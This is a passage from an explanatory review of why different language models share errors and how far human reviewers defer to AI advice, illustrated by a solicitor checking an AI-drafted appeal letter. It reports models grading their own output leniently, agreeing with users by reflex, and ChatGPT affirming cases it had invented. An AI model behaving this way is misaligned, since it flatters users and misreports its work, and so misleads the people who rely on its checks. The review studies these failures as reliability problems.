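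Their experiment compared each model with itself, so it supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that preference optimisation is the main driver of monoculture. Training that makes a model repeat its most common answer more reliably will raise the correlation between its own runs, even if it doesn't make the model more like other models. The results for *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, fit this reading. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered Llama's correlation with itself from 0.85 to 0.54, with little loss of accuracy. The experiment therefore helps to explain why asking the same model again is a weak check, but not why Claude and Gemini make the same mistakes.

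Shared data and distillation are the usually suspected causes of errors that models from different companies have in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) studied 38 models and found that pairs whose open-ended writing was organised more alike also shared more wrong answers, even after allowing for meaning and accuracy. Tieman and Markou suspect that converging data, designs and training pipelines are responsible, and perhaps distillation too, but call this an intuition. Training otherwise identical models on more and less similar text would test the data explanation directly.

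### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer will appear to share an error. Suppose two models make independent mistakes on 5% of questions, and both are marked wrong on another 3% because of errors in the key. Their measured error correlation will be about 0.36, when the true figure is 0. For models that make mistakes on 20% of questions, the same key errors produce a correlation of only 0.11. Errors in the key could therefore make better models appear to share more errors, which is the trend that Kim's and Goel's groups reported.

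Benchmark answer keys are wrong often enough to matter. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for questions on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key. For one question, the key's preferred answer on Japanese business etiquette said that women should take the lead in meetings. However, the 95% figure relies on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which weighed assessments from several other strong models. If those models shared a misconception, they could all have rejected a correct key.

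Two results suggest that errors in the answer keys do not fully explain why models make the same mistakes. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, and the key is therefore hard to dispute, Kohli found that the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Chen tested 18 models on 63 difficult programming problems, graded the programs by running them, and found that all 18 failed on the same five problems. Neither result shows how much of the capability trend would remain if the keys had no errors.

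### Hard questions and tempting options

Some questions are hard for everyone, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that this alone makes failures coincide. Kohli tested this explanation by sorting the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. Kohli then simulated the models' errors, keeping each model's actual error rate within each group but making its errors independent of the other models'. Shared difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. With ten groups it accounted for 13.5%, and on all three datasets at least 66% of the gap remained unexplained.

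This control measures what is hard for people, so a sentence pair that people find easy and models find hard adds to the unexplained part. Dividing the errors this way is useful for a review chain because a lawyer working alone has a fair chance of catching a mistake that only models tend to make, but is less likely to catch it if she adopts a model's verdict.

However, people would not have caught all of the shared errors. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of pairs on which human annotators disagreed most, and only five were in the third on which they disagreed least. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the same wrong answer as the panel.

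Wrong options also differ in how tempting they are. The 33% chance rate on Helm assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones, and CAPA makes the same assumption. Tieman and Markou instead estimated the chance rate for each pair from the wrong answers of the other 36 models. Wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if models chose evenly among the wrong options. Pairs still shared more errors than this stricter baseline predicted, but the baseline adjusts only for how tempting the options are, so some of the excess may come from question difficulty.

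The stricter baseline helps identify pairs of models that are unusually alike. The uncorrected rate matters more to the solicitor, because if every model on the market is prone to the 30-day error, any of them may confirm it.

### Shared prompts, seeds and answer letters

The way researchers run a test can also make errors coincide. Programs that pick words at random start from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices. Ali put the same questions to a model in many rounds. The model tended to get groups of questions right or wrong together when all the questions in a round shared a seed or a set of worked examples, but not when each answer had its own seed.

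Models can also favour particular letters on multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, answered "A" 81% of the time. Two models with that habit would give many of the same wrong answers even if they hadn't learned any of the same falsehoods. When Ali reordered the answer options, the largest pattern beyond overall skill followed the letters rather than the questions. But Ali tested whether certain groups of questions tend to be answered wrongly together, not whether two models choose the same wrong answer.

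*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests more directly whether models give the same wrong answers. Its estimate of how often they would match by chance accounts for the answer letters each model tends to pick. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still appeared to share some confident errors, but the test had only 46 questions and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

Kohli's models answered in words, so letters could not have affected them. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature all left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. These checks rule out one peculiar prompt as the cause. But all nine models received the same prompt each time, so the checks don't show what happens when each model gets a different one. Begin and colleagues varied the prompts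 within a group by giving each of ten Llama copies a role, such as sceptic or domain expert. The error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, so part of the overlap between copies came from giving them all the same prompt.

### From multiple choice to professional advice

Results from multiple-choice tests may not apply to free-text work like the tenant's letter, because the format can change the results a great deal. Chen gave a large pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without. Without the options, every model got the same ten questions wrong, whereas with them at least one model answered each question correctly. When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one will often guess correctly, which hides shared failures that free-text answers reveal. Some of the change came from the questions becoming harder, since average accuracy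 also fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five AI judges did the grading.

That result concerns how often models are wrong on the same question, but a reviewer also needs to know whether they give the same wrong answer. Free text allows many more wrong answers than a list of options, so two models that are both wrong may match less often. Multiple-choice tests could therefore understate how often models fail together and overstate how often they agree on a wrong answer. Chen's data don't show which effect is larger for two models.

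*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice legal questions, is the closest of these studies to the solicitor's work. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but someone who polled them all would have had no dependable way to tell which answer was right.

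Most of the models in the 2025 studies are also now old, but Chen's June 2026 study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Tieman and Markou's September study included GPT-5.6. Both still found overlapping errors. Neither study covers the models released in late 2026, and error correlations can't be predicted from accuracy alone. A newer model may make far fewer mistakes in letters like the tenant's but share a larger proportion of its remaining mistakes with competing models.

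## How an AI's answer changes what a human reviewer sees

A reviewer who consults an AI adopts its errors only to the extent that she defers to it. The law firm example assumed 50% deference for convenience. Experiments now allow rough estimates, mostly by comparing how well people do when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong. The estimates range from about 10% to about 60%, depending on who is reviewing, what they are checking and how they receive the AI's answer.

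### From the model's error to the reviewer's

Without the AI's answer, the solicitor might have noticed that she didn't know the appeal period and checked the statute. Seeing an answer first can remove that doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI nearly always got wrong.

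In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. In the second, the average confidence rating rose from 30 to 76 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People who would have admitted ignorance now had an answer and felt sure of it. In a review chain, admitting ignorance often leads to an outside check.

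The AI's answer also narrows the reviewer's search. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of X-rays, first alone and six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers also made slightly fewer fixations, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47, and that each was slightly shorter. These small changes seem unlikely to explain the whole drop. Readers may also have looked at the cancer and thought it less suspicious because it had no mark. The sample was small, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening.

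Unlike this software, a chatbot also gives reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of presenting them to 101 American radiologists, who diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its errors, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI. The single diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

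When the AI's first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists shown the list gave that same diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's mistakes.

Their data support the second claim less well. Radiologists who saw only the diagnosis rejected wrong answers about as often as those who also saw the step-by-step reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 91% of the time if it didn't, which suggests they weren't checking the reasoning closely. The formats also changed GPT-4's answers: it was wrong on four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the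 diagnosis alone and seven with the list. Some of the differences between the groups may therefore come from which cases GPT-4 got wrong. On cases where it was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage.

Reasons also make it harder to disagree. If the AI backs its answer of 30 days with a paragraph on how courts count time, a solicitor who disagrees has to find the flaw in that paragraph, or at least be ready to explain why she ignored it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. It also notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Experiments have tested this part of the process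 less than the others, but it would make accepting the answer easier than rejecting it for a reviewer who is only uneasy.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on whether reviewers accept an AI's suggestions. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

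People outside medicine do something similar. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They let participants consult a chatbot while reasoning and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants in the first study opened the chat in more than half of trials. When they did, they followed right answers over 90% of the time and wrong ones about 80%. Accuracy was about 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong.

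Novices in a Chinese teaching hospital were much harder to mislead. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had medical trainees classify 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. Software trained on over 40,000 cases gave one group each nodule's features and probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans. When it was wrong, the trainees rejected its answer in two thirds of their judgements.

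| People | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Participants with a chatbot, Shaw and Nave | 71% | 31% | 40 |
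| Medical trainees, He and colleagues | 77.2% | 66.7% | 10.5 |

The last column is t from Strigini and colleagues' formula, which equals deference if people would have judged both sets of cases equally well on their own. That may not hold for the trainees. If the software failed on scans that people find easy, their deference was higher than 10.5%. The tasks also differed. Dratsch's radiologists chose from several categories on a scale and saw a suggested one, while He's trainees chose between two options, saw a probability, and knew that the software made mistakes. The table therefore can't show that trainees resist bad advice better than radiologists do.

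These experiments used unusually high error rates, between one case in six and about one in three where the rate is known. They show that people can be misled, but not how often this happens at work. A rarer error might be more dangerous, because a reviewer who has seen a hundred good answers has little reason to suspect the next one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *NEJM AI*) reports a trial that came closer to ordinary chatbot use, run in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers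 planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Doctors with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18 points. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted drop in correct diagnoses on the altered cases was about 37 points.

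Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that training doesn't eliminate deference, but not whether training reduces it. No group worked without AI, so the trial also can't show whether the doctors who saw planted errors did worse than they would have alone. They may have gained as much from the three good recommendations as they lost from the bad ones.

### Ignoring good advice

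Reviewers don't always adopt an AI's answer, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors up to six difficult cases and an hour to work on them (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. Those doctors scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for the others and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

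After statistical adjustment, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. The doctors with access thus got about an eighth of the possible gain, although the confidence interval runs from a loss to half the possible gain. They may have deferred little to the model, or they may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, whereas the doctors typed their own questions, and most of them used such models less than once a month, if at all. Qazi's doctors, by contrast, received finished recommendations, which are easier to adopt.

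Doctors may now get more from these models than they did in 2023. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial report, mentions a later GPT-4 trial with a modest improvement and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors have AI training or a workflow designed for collaboration. As these gains grow, wrong answers could also do more harm, unless doctors learn to tell when the model is wrong.

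A trial in two hospitals in western China gives a different kind of contrary evidence. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist either directly or after speaking with a chatbot. The chatbot took the patient's history and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. They took this as compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply copied the AI's conclusions.

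The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but several features of the trial make deference hard to detect. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and they read it on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste its text into their notes. Many notes were blank. When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it rarely disagreed with the chatbot's, so they would usually have written the same note whether they adopted the report or reasoned independently. The doctors also seem to have used the AI's suggestions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated the system useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named the preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. To measure deference, the researchers would have had to look separately at the reports that were wrong.

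### Too much trust and too little at once

The trainees in He's study went against the software in 23% of judgements where it was right and sided with it in 33% where it was wrong, so they trusted it too little in some cases and too much in others. If they had always agreed with it, they would have been right 83% of the time instead of 75.5%, but they would have made all five of its mistakes. Deferring more or less overall can't fix both problems, so the trainees needed a better sense of when the software was wrong.

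The breast-screening readers caught fewer cancers when the software left them unmarked, but on healthy cases that it marked by mistake, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. One normal mammogram carried three marks with low suspicion scores, and two of the ten readers wrongly flagged it, compared with six without the software. The low scores may have reassured them. An unmarked image works like an approval in a review chain, so these readers leaned towards the more harmful pattern in the law firm example, in which reviewers defer to approvals and discount objections.

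People can also err by misjudging how much an AI's opinion adds. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. The AI's help still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they missed much of the possible benefit. According to the paper, people can also make the opposite mistake, *correlation neglect*, in which they count evidence twice when the AI's information overlaps with their own.

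Suppose the solicitor vaguely remembers 30 days from a web page and thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the figure is right. If an AI's approval is independent of her memory and four times as likely for a correct letter as for a wrong one, it should raise the odds to 12 to 1. But if the AI learned the figure from the same page, its approval adds almost no evidence, and the odds should stay near 3 to 1. If she ignores the overlap, she will still believe 12 to 1. If she gives the approval a quarter of its weight, she will multiply her odds by the fourth root of 4, about 1.4, and end up at about 4 to 1. That is nearly right in this case, but she would be far too doubtful if the AI had consulted a separate source.

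*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that when people treat overlapping signals as independent (correlation neglect), an informative AI can make their decisions worse than having no AI advice. Telling reviewers to trust AI more, or less, is therefore poor guidance unless they also know where its answer came from. The strength of correlation neglect in practice remains uncertain. The experiment with the workers could barely measure it because their evidence overlapped little with the AI's.

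### What raises or lowers deference

The AI's wrong suggestions misled the most experienced of Dratsch's radiologists much less than the least experienced, probably because the experienced ones had firmer opinions of their own. Their accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The size of the gap between the groups is uncertain because the study had only 27 people across three levels of experience.

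Experience with the AI may affect reviewers differently from experience with the task. In a study by He and colleagues, some trainees attended a workshop with AI-annotated scans before they began. With the software's help, these trainees rejected 15.5% of its correct verdicts, compared with 22.8% for the other trainees, but they rejected its wrong verdicts no more often. The workshop appeared to help trainees reject wrong verdicts only when the researchers set the threshold for an AI verdict of cancer at 95% probability instead of 50%.

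**A record of reliability.** People have good reason to defer to an adviser that has usually been right. Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, but no group started with a less reliable AI, so the experiment can't show how much that record mattered. PsyPost notes that Shaw and Nave's participants were more likely to surrender their judgement if they had more trust in technology generally. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

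The film questions were close to a worst case for checking, since participants could hardly check the answer once they had forgotten the scene. At the other extreme, software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy lets the doctor look at the marked spot immediately. In one trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* covers, such software raised the share of examinations that found a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. The review suggests that AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis because detections are easier to check, but nobody has tested this directly.

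There is little direct evidence about time pressure. Marcoccia and colleagues report that neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy eliminated the effect that Shaw and Nave found. Checking the AI's suggestions also takes time. The breast-screening readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. A reader with a fixed time for each case would have less time left for the unmarked areas.

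**Accountability.** RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports that, after the mammography study, Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their decisions and showing them how probable each AI output is could reduce automation bias. The film experiments suggest that consequences have a modest effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among participants with access to the AI, those with money at stake consulted it on 4.5 of six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and got 16% of answers right, compared with 11%. People without AI got about 28% right whether or not money was at stake.

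If wrong advice replaces a person's own answer some of the time, these figures imply that deference fell from about 61% to 41%. Participants also declined to answer more often (8% of the time instead of 2%), though people without AI who faced the same stakes declined 41% of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but it didn't. Ten cents is far less than the stakes of a negligence claim, so professional liability might have a larger effect. It might also push a reviewer towards the AI's answer, if she expects to be blamed for overruling it.

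Software can also include built-in warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of one, with a design much like Qazi's. Another option is to have reviewers write down their own judgement first, but this may have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little if they saw them afterwards. The same effect may make an early suggestion more helpful when it is right and more misleading when it is wrong.

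### Whether people given the same advice make the same errors

Few experiments have tested whether shared advice leads reviewers to the same mistakes, but a study of human forecasters suggests that a shared source of information makes people more likely to be wrong together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used records of a forecasting tournament in which some people worked in teams and saw each other's predictions. Two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams, after adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster skill. People who had received the same training shared no extra errors. The teams may not have been formed at random, so something other than the shared predictions could explain part of the difference.

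Spiro looked for the same effect from AI among forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website. The study examined whether the crowd's forecasts moved towards those of language models on 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They did, but no more than one would expect from both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The crowd's forecasts were also considerably more accurate than the models', so its members had little reason to defer to them.

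He and colleagues measured shared errors directly and found that they were less frequent when trainees got the same AI advice. For each scan a trainee got wrong, they counted how many of the other 83 people in the group had also got it wrong. The average was 47 without AI and 26 with it. Some of that drop came from trainees making fewer mistakes. But errors were also less concentrated on the same scans, because an even spread would have given averages of about 27 and 20, and the excess over those figures fell from about 20 to about 6.

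The researchers also formed committees of three and took the majority verdict. Without AI, the committees were right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 points below what independent errors would have produced. With AI, they were right 82.6% of the time, and the shortfall was 2.3 points. AI help only during training made individual trainees more accurate when they later worked without AI, but it raised the committees' shortfall to 6.4 points, perhaps because the trainees had learned to look for the same things.

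These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which joint failures come from variation in difficulty. Unaided trainees tended to fail on the same hard scans. The software was right on most scans and probably made many of the hard ones easier, which evened out the difficulty. If the trainees had nearly always followed the software, it would have added variation, because they would have failed together on the five scans it got wrong. Most of them did not follow it on those scans.

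The solicitor and the partner are in a less favourable position than the people who used the lung software. Those people were making a fresh diagnosis, so the software's errors had no special connection with the cases that needed catching. When reviewers ask the first model about its own draft, its errors are connected with the mistakes they need to catch. Sharing its advice could therefore make the reviewers' errors coincide, even if it would have made them more independent on an ordinary set of cases.

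## Asking an AI to check the answer: the same model again, or a different one

The solicitor checked the letter in a new session of the AI that had drafted it. She could instead have asked in the original conversation, tried another model from the same developer, or gone to a different company. Each of these options shares less with the first answer than the one before it:

| Where she asks | What changes | What stays the same |
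|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The question | The conversation, the weights and the training data |
| New session of the same model | The conversation, including any chance slips in it | The weights and the training data |
| Another model in the family | The weights, at least in part | Much of the training data and many training methods |
| Another developer's model | The weights and the details of training | Much of the public training data |

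None of these changes supplies a fact that the solicitor left out. If the appeal period depends on which court made the order, and her question doesn't mention the court, every model has to answer without that fact, and they may all give the period for the most common case.

### In the same conversation

If the solicitor asks for a check in the same conversation where the model drafted the letter, the model starts from text that includes its own answer of 30 days. Models tend to be lenient with such text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten frontier models often rated the same output more favourably when it appeared as their own work, for example when judging whether code was correct. The bias was strongest for output the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for work by people or other models.

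Models often miss errors in their own output that they can correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in both settings and called the difference in performance a "blind spot". It averaged 64.5% across models, but was only 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models used words like "but" and "however" much more often when replying to other people's errors. Making a model continue from such a word led it to correct more of its own errors, so the problem was partly that nothing had prompted it to reconsider.

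A new session should therefore help a lot. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each containing five planted errors. Claude reviewed them once or twice in the conversation that produced them, or in new sessions with or without the original request. In a later experiment, Song gave the same material to models from other developers. The table shows each reviewer's average results. F1 combines the two percentages before it into one score.

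| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, new session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
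| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

The new session did no better than a single review in the original conversation, within the margin of error. Song first reported a clear advantage but withdrew that claim after rechecking the records. One of the three same-conversation runs contained findings that Song couldn't confirm were real model output, and the advantage was no longer significant without that run.

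A review in a new session did beat a second review in the same conversation. That may be partly because Claude was asked in the second review to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so a model that obeyed would have left out errors it had already reported. Even so, a solicitor shouldn't expect much from asking "are you sure?"

The experiment may also understate the benefit of reviewing in a new session. Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so when it reviewed the work in the original conversation, it wasn't defending mistakes it had made there.

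### Errors that come back every time

Claude found largely the same errors whether or not it could see the original conversation. Of the errors that either kind of review found, both found about 60%. Two new sessions had a similar overlap, 52%, so removing the conversation didn't seem to change which errors Claude could detect.

On some questions, a model gives the same wrong answer almost every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these *self-consistent errors*. When a model's most likely answer to a question was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same thing as the first. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample. But the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so these made up a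 growing share of the remaining errors.

Repetition is therefore a poor test for self-consistent errors. A common way to detect errors is to ask a question several times and distrust the answer if it varies. Tan and colleagues scored this method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. The method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. If the AI consistently answers that the appeal period is 30 days, asking it ten times will make the solicitor more confident without helping them find out whether that is correct.

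Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeating a model's judgement adds. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether an answer agreed with a reference answer they could see. Each model judged each of 250 items ten times under three different prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgements. On the part of the test where half the answers were correct, judgements of the same item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. By Kish's formula, ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even at the lowest correlation, no number of repetitions could be equivalent to more than two independent judgements.

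These models had the reference answer and didn't have to remember any facts, so their repeated mistakes must have come partly from how they compared the two answers. Giving the solicitor's AI the text of the statute would help with a missing fact, but if the AI misreads the statute, it may misread it the same way each time.

Rewording the question doesn't reliably help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* draws on runs by 53 people on a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it gave consistent but wrong answers to everyone who tried, though only two or three people tried each question on average. In a smaller test, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's consistent answers were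 wrong. Some of these errors are due to wrong answer keys and a tendency to avoid option D.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. A new session also leaves this bias in place, though it should remove a model's leniency towards text that appears as its own turn. If the draft explains the 30 days as the model would have, the explanation will still look convincing to the model when she pastes it into a blank window.

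### Asking "is this correct?"

The solicitor's question gave the AI an answer to agree with. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and Song cites research suggesting that this makes the models inclined to agree with users. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* raises a similar concern about patients who arrive with their own diagnosis, since a chatbot may repeat a mistaken diagnosis instead of correcting it. A New York lawyer hoping for reassurance asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real, and it told him they were.

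Some of this comes from the models' tendency to say yes. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open models a series of claims, each followed by "Is this claim true?", and compared the probabilities of yes and no. Pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. The researchers then raised the threshold for a yes so that each model accepted about as many claims as a more accurate method that read its internal activity. False agreement fell to 13.3%, so more than half of it had come from how readily the models said yes. Switching to another developer's model wouldn't remove this tendency if the new model has it too.

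It works better to have the second model answer the question itself. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared the two approaches, using a second model that was usually more accurate than the first:

| Test | Asking whether the answer is correct | Comparing the two models' own answers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 0.52 | 0.76 |
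| Trivia with a supporting text | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Trivia without one | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | 0.60 | 0.90 |

These are AUROC scores, so asking directly was barely better than chance on three of the four tests. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had to answer the direct question with an immediate yes or no. A current model that reasons before it replies would probably do much better. But the comparison still favours asking an open question, because a model that hasn't seen the draft can't simply accept it.

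For the solicitor, that means asking "How long does a tenant have to appeal against this order?" in a new session, without the letter, and comparing the answer with the draft. If the answer is 21 days, she has a reason to check the statute. If it's 30, the same as the draft, she has learned less, since the model may give 30 every time. The method suits claims with short answers. A letter that weighs up whether to appeal or negotiate has no single answer to compare, but she can still ask separately about each date and sum in it.

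Asking for errors has the opposite weakness. Song's prompt told reviewers to look for errors and listed five things to check. Claude's new sessions reported 4.5 problems per document on average, of which 3.1 didn't match a planted error. Some of those may have been real faults, but a lawyer would have to look into all of them. Reporting too many problems is still the safer bias for a consulted model, provided the lawyer has time to check its objections and doesn't start ignoring them.

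### A larger relative or a rival

Another model from the same family may have information the first one lacks, particularly if it is larger or newer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares how well models check their own solutions, solutions from the same family and solutions from other families. Checking across families often helped more than checking within one, and self-checking helped little on any task. Stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking those from other families. If that trend continues, it will matter more which model a reviewer consults.

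Tan and colleagues found that the size of the second model could matter more than its family. They tried to detect self-consistent errors by a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B, using a classifier trained on the internal activity of a model as it read the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B's own activity alone, the AUROC was 0.825. Adding a second model raised it to these values:

| Second model | Same family (Qwen) | Different family (Llama) |
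|---|---|---|
| About 3 billion parameters | 0.836 | 0.845 |
| About 70 billion parameters | 0.869 | 0.879 |

Moving to the larger model added about 0.033, while changing model families added about 0.01. Chatbot users can't train such a classifier, but the result is a reason not to choose a weak model just because another company made it.

The same study has a more encouraging result for using a model from a different developer. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. That is far below the overlaps on multiple-choice tests, perhaps because these questions had free-text answers. But the figure leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only occasionally, and a model may also approve a wrong answer that it would never have produced. The figure is therefore closer to a lower limit on c, the share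 of the first model's errors that the consulted model misses, than to an estimate of it.

### One review from each model

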